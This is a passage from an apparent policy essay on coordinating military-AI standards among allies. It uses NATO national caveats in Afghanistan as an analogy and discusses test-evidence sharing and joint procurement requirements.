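State A also has a reason to hide its worst results if it expects state B to refuse the system after seeing them. The more the allies depend on joint use, the more a bad result could harm state A. Agreeing in advance which results each side must share would reduce this problem.

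The most detailed recent disclosures about the United States came from a domestic auditor, the GAO, after a Senate committee asked for a review. The auditors could question officials about unfilled posts and missed meetings, and any ally can now read their findings. The findings don't include the error rate of any particular model, so state B would still have to ask for that.

### National caveats in Afghanistan

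Before military AI, NATO had long experience with members joining missions on their own terms. During the war in Afghanistan, governments set limits, called *national caveats*, on what their troops could do in ISAF, the NATO-led force there. Each contingent had a "red card" officer who could tell ISAF's commanders that the country would not join an operation.

Saideman and Auerswald (2012), in *Comparing Caveats*, interviewed about 85 senior officials and officers to find out why caveats differed so much. They cite estimates of 50 to 80 known caveats. Of the 16 contingents that had more than 500 soldiers in late 2009, they rated six as having tight caveats, four medium and four loose. The other two, Canada and France, had moved from medium to loose.

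German troops mostly had to stay in the north, which was calmer than the rest of the country. Until 2009 they could use lethal force only if an attack was under way or imminent, so they could not fire on fighters who were retreating. Canadian commanders at first had to ask Ottawa before operations that carried a significant risk of harming civilians.

#### What the caveats protected

The caveats protected political consent at home. The German parliament has to approve each deployment, and the defence ministry wrote the terms to win as much support as possible. Without the limits, Germany might have sent fewer soldiers or none, so commanders who complained about the restrictions may have wanted a contingent that Germany would never have sent.

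Some caveats also protected people. In Somalia in the 1990s, Canadian soldiers beat a prisoner to death, and two heads of the armed forces lost their jobs in the resulting crisis. In the early years of the Afghan war, Canada's top officers wanted to avoid another such disaster, so they kept close control over risky operations. German officers prioritized avoiding casualties. Saideman and Auerswald don't estimate how many lives the caveats saved.

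#### What they cost the coalition

Officials in Ottawa sometimes took 24 hours or more to answer a request. In 2008 a team of French military advisers and the Afghan battalion it was mentoring arrived about a day late for an important operation because the team needed permission from Paris. German advisers stayed behind when the Afghan battalions they trained left the north.

Auerswald and Saideman's *NATO at War* (2014) argues that caveats, together with shortages of troops and equipment, eased pressure on insurgents and forced the United States to nearly double its troops in 2009, but it doesn't separate the effect of the caveats from that of the shortages. The loss of influence for countries that restricted their troops is clearer. Canada had more influence than Germany in Afghanistan, despite having fewer troops there, because Canadian soldiers did more of what the coalition asked.

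A witness who had been with the force in Kabul in 2004 told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the restrictions were "a huge problem" but also "completely legitimate" (openparliament.ca).

#### Did refusal raise anyone else's standard?

The caveats show that a strict member can stay in an alliance and keep its own limits, but they are little evidence that its refusal makes others stricter. Rick Hillier, the Canadian general who commanded the whole force in 2004, often used other countries' troops because his own country's were too restricted. Missions that Canadian soldiers were not allowed to carry out could still go ahead with less restricted ones.

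The same could happen with AI. If state B refuses coordinates from state A's model, the coalition can send them to state C's guns. If the model wrongly reports 50 civilian vehicles a day as tanks and state C fires on every report, state B has kept to its own rules but has not protected the people in those vehicles.

In Afghanistan, allies mostly pressed each other to loosen the limits on how their troops could be used. Several NATO summits concentrated on reducing these limits, known as caveats. After Nicolas Sarkozy became president in 2007, he concluded that French influence in NATO depended on doing more, and France sent its troops to more dangerous areas. This is what we would expect if alliance pressure lowers standards. Canada's limits loosened for a domestic reason, when Hillier took charge of its armed forces in 2005. Germany allowed some offensive operations in 2009 as the fighting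 spread north, so the enemy's actions also mattered.

After years of complaints, six of the 16 contingents still had tight limits. Of the eight countries that had coalition governments for at least part of the period, all but Denmark had significant caveats. Saideman and Auerswald explain that coalition parties have to compromise before they send troops, and that the resulting conditions are hard to change because several parties must agree again. If governments limit AI in the same way, a restriction negotiated because of one faulty model could stay in force long after the supplier had replaced that model.

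AI caveats could have one advantage over the Afghan ones, because they could specify the evidence that would remove them. No amount of testing by another army would have persuaded the German parliament to let its soldiers fight in the south. But state B could declare that its guns will not fire on state A's coordinates in snow until the model has classified 2,995 suitable pictures without an error. State A would then know exactly what to do to get state B's guns. This works only if state B writes the limit down. In Afghanistan, commanders discovered some unofficial caveats only when they asked for help, and more than one commander called them "insidious".

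### When the argument holds

Strict allies can raise other states' standards if they publish requirements that suppliers can build to, including the numerical thresholds that the British and Australian policies leave out. Governments could base a joint requirement on the properties in the European Defence Agency's white paper if they added limits to those properties.

The allies must also buy enough to cover the supplier's cost of meeting their requirements. In the worked example, that means buying 600 drones at €10,000 each. The requirements should concern something the supplier must settle early, such as the training data, because a supplier can easily limit a change of settings to one customer. The requirements must also be compatible with what the largest customer wants.

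State B needs access to test evidence to tell whether it has received the better-tested model. Other customers need the same evidence to take full advantage of the model, since an army that doesn't know its drone works in snow may leave it unused all winter.

Refusal raises standards only when the coalition cannot easily replace the ally that refuses. If state B has the only guns within range, state A has a strong reason to collect the winter pictures. If state C has guns there too, the coalition can use those instead, and B may do better to offer A a week on its snowy test range. B also has its own reason to help, because strict allies often gain more from improving the weakest system in a mission than from perfecting their own.
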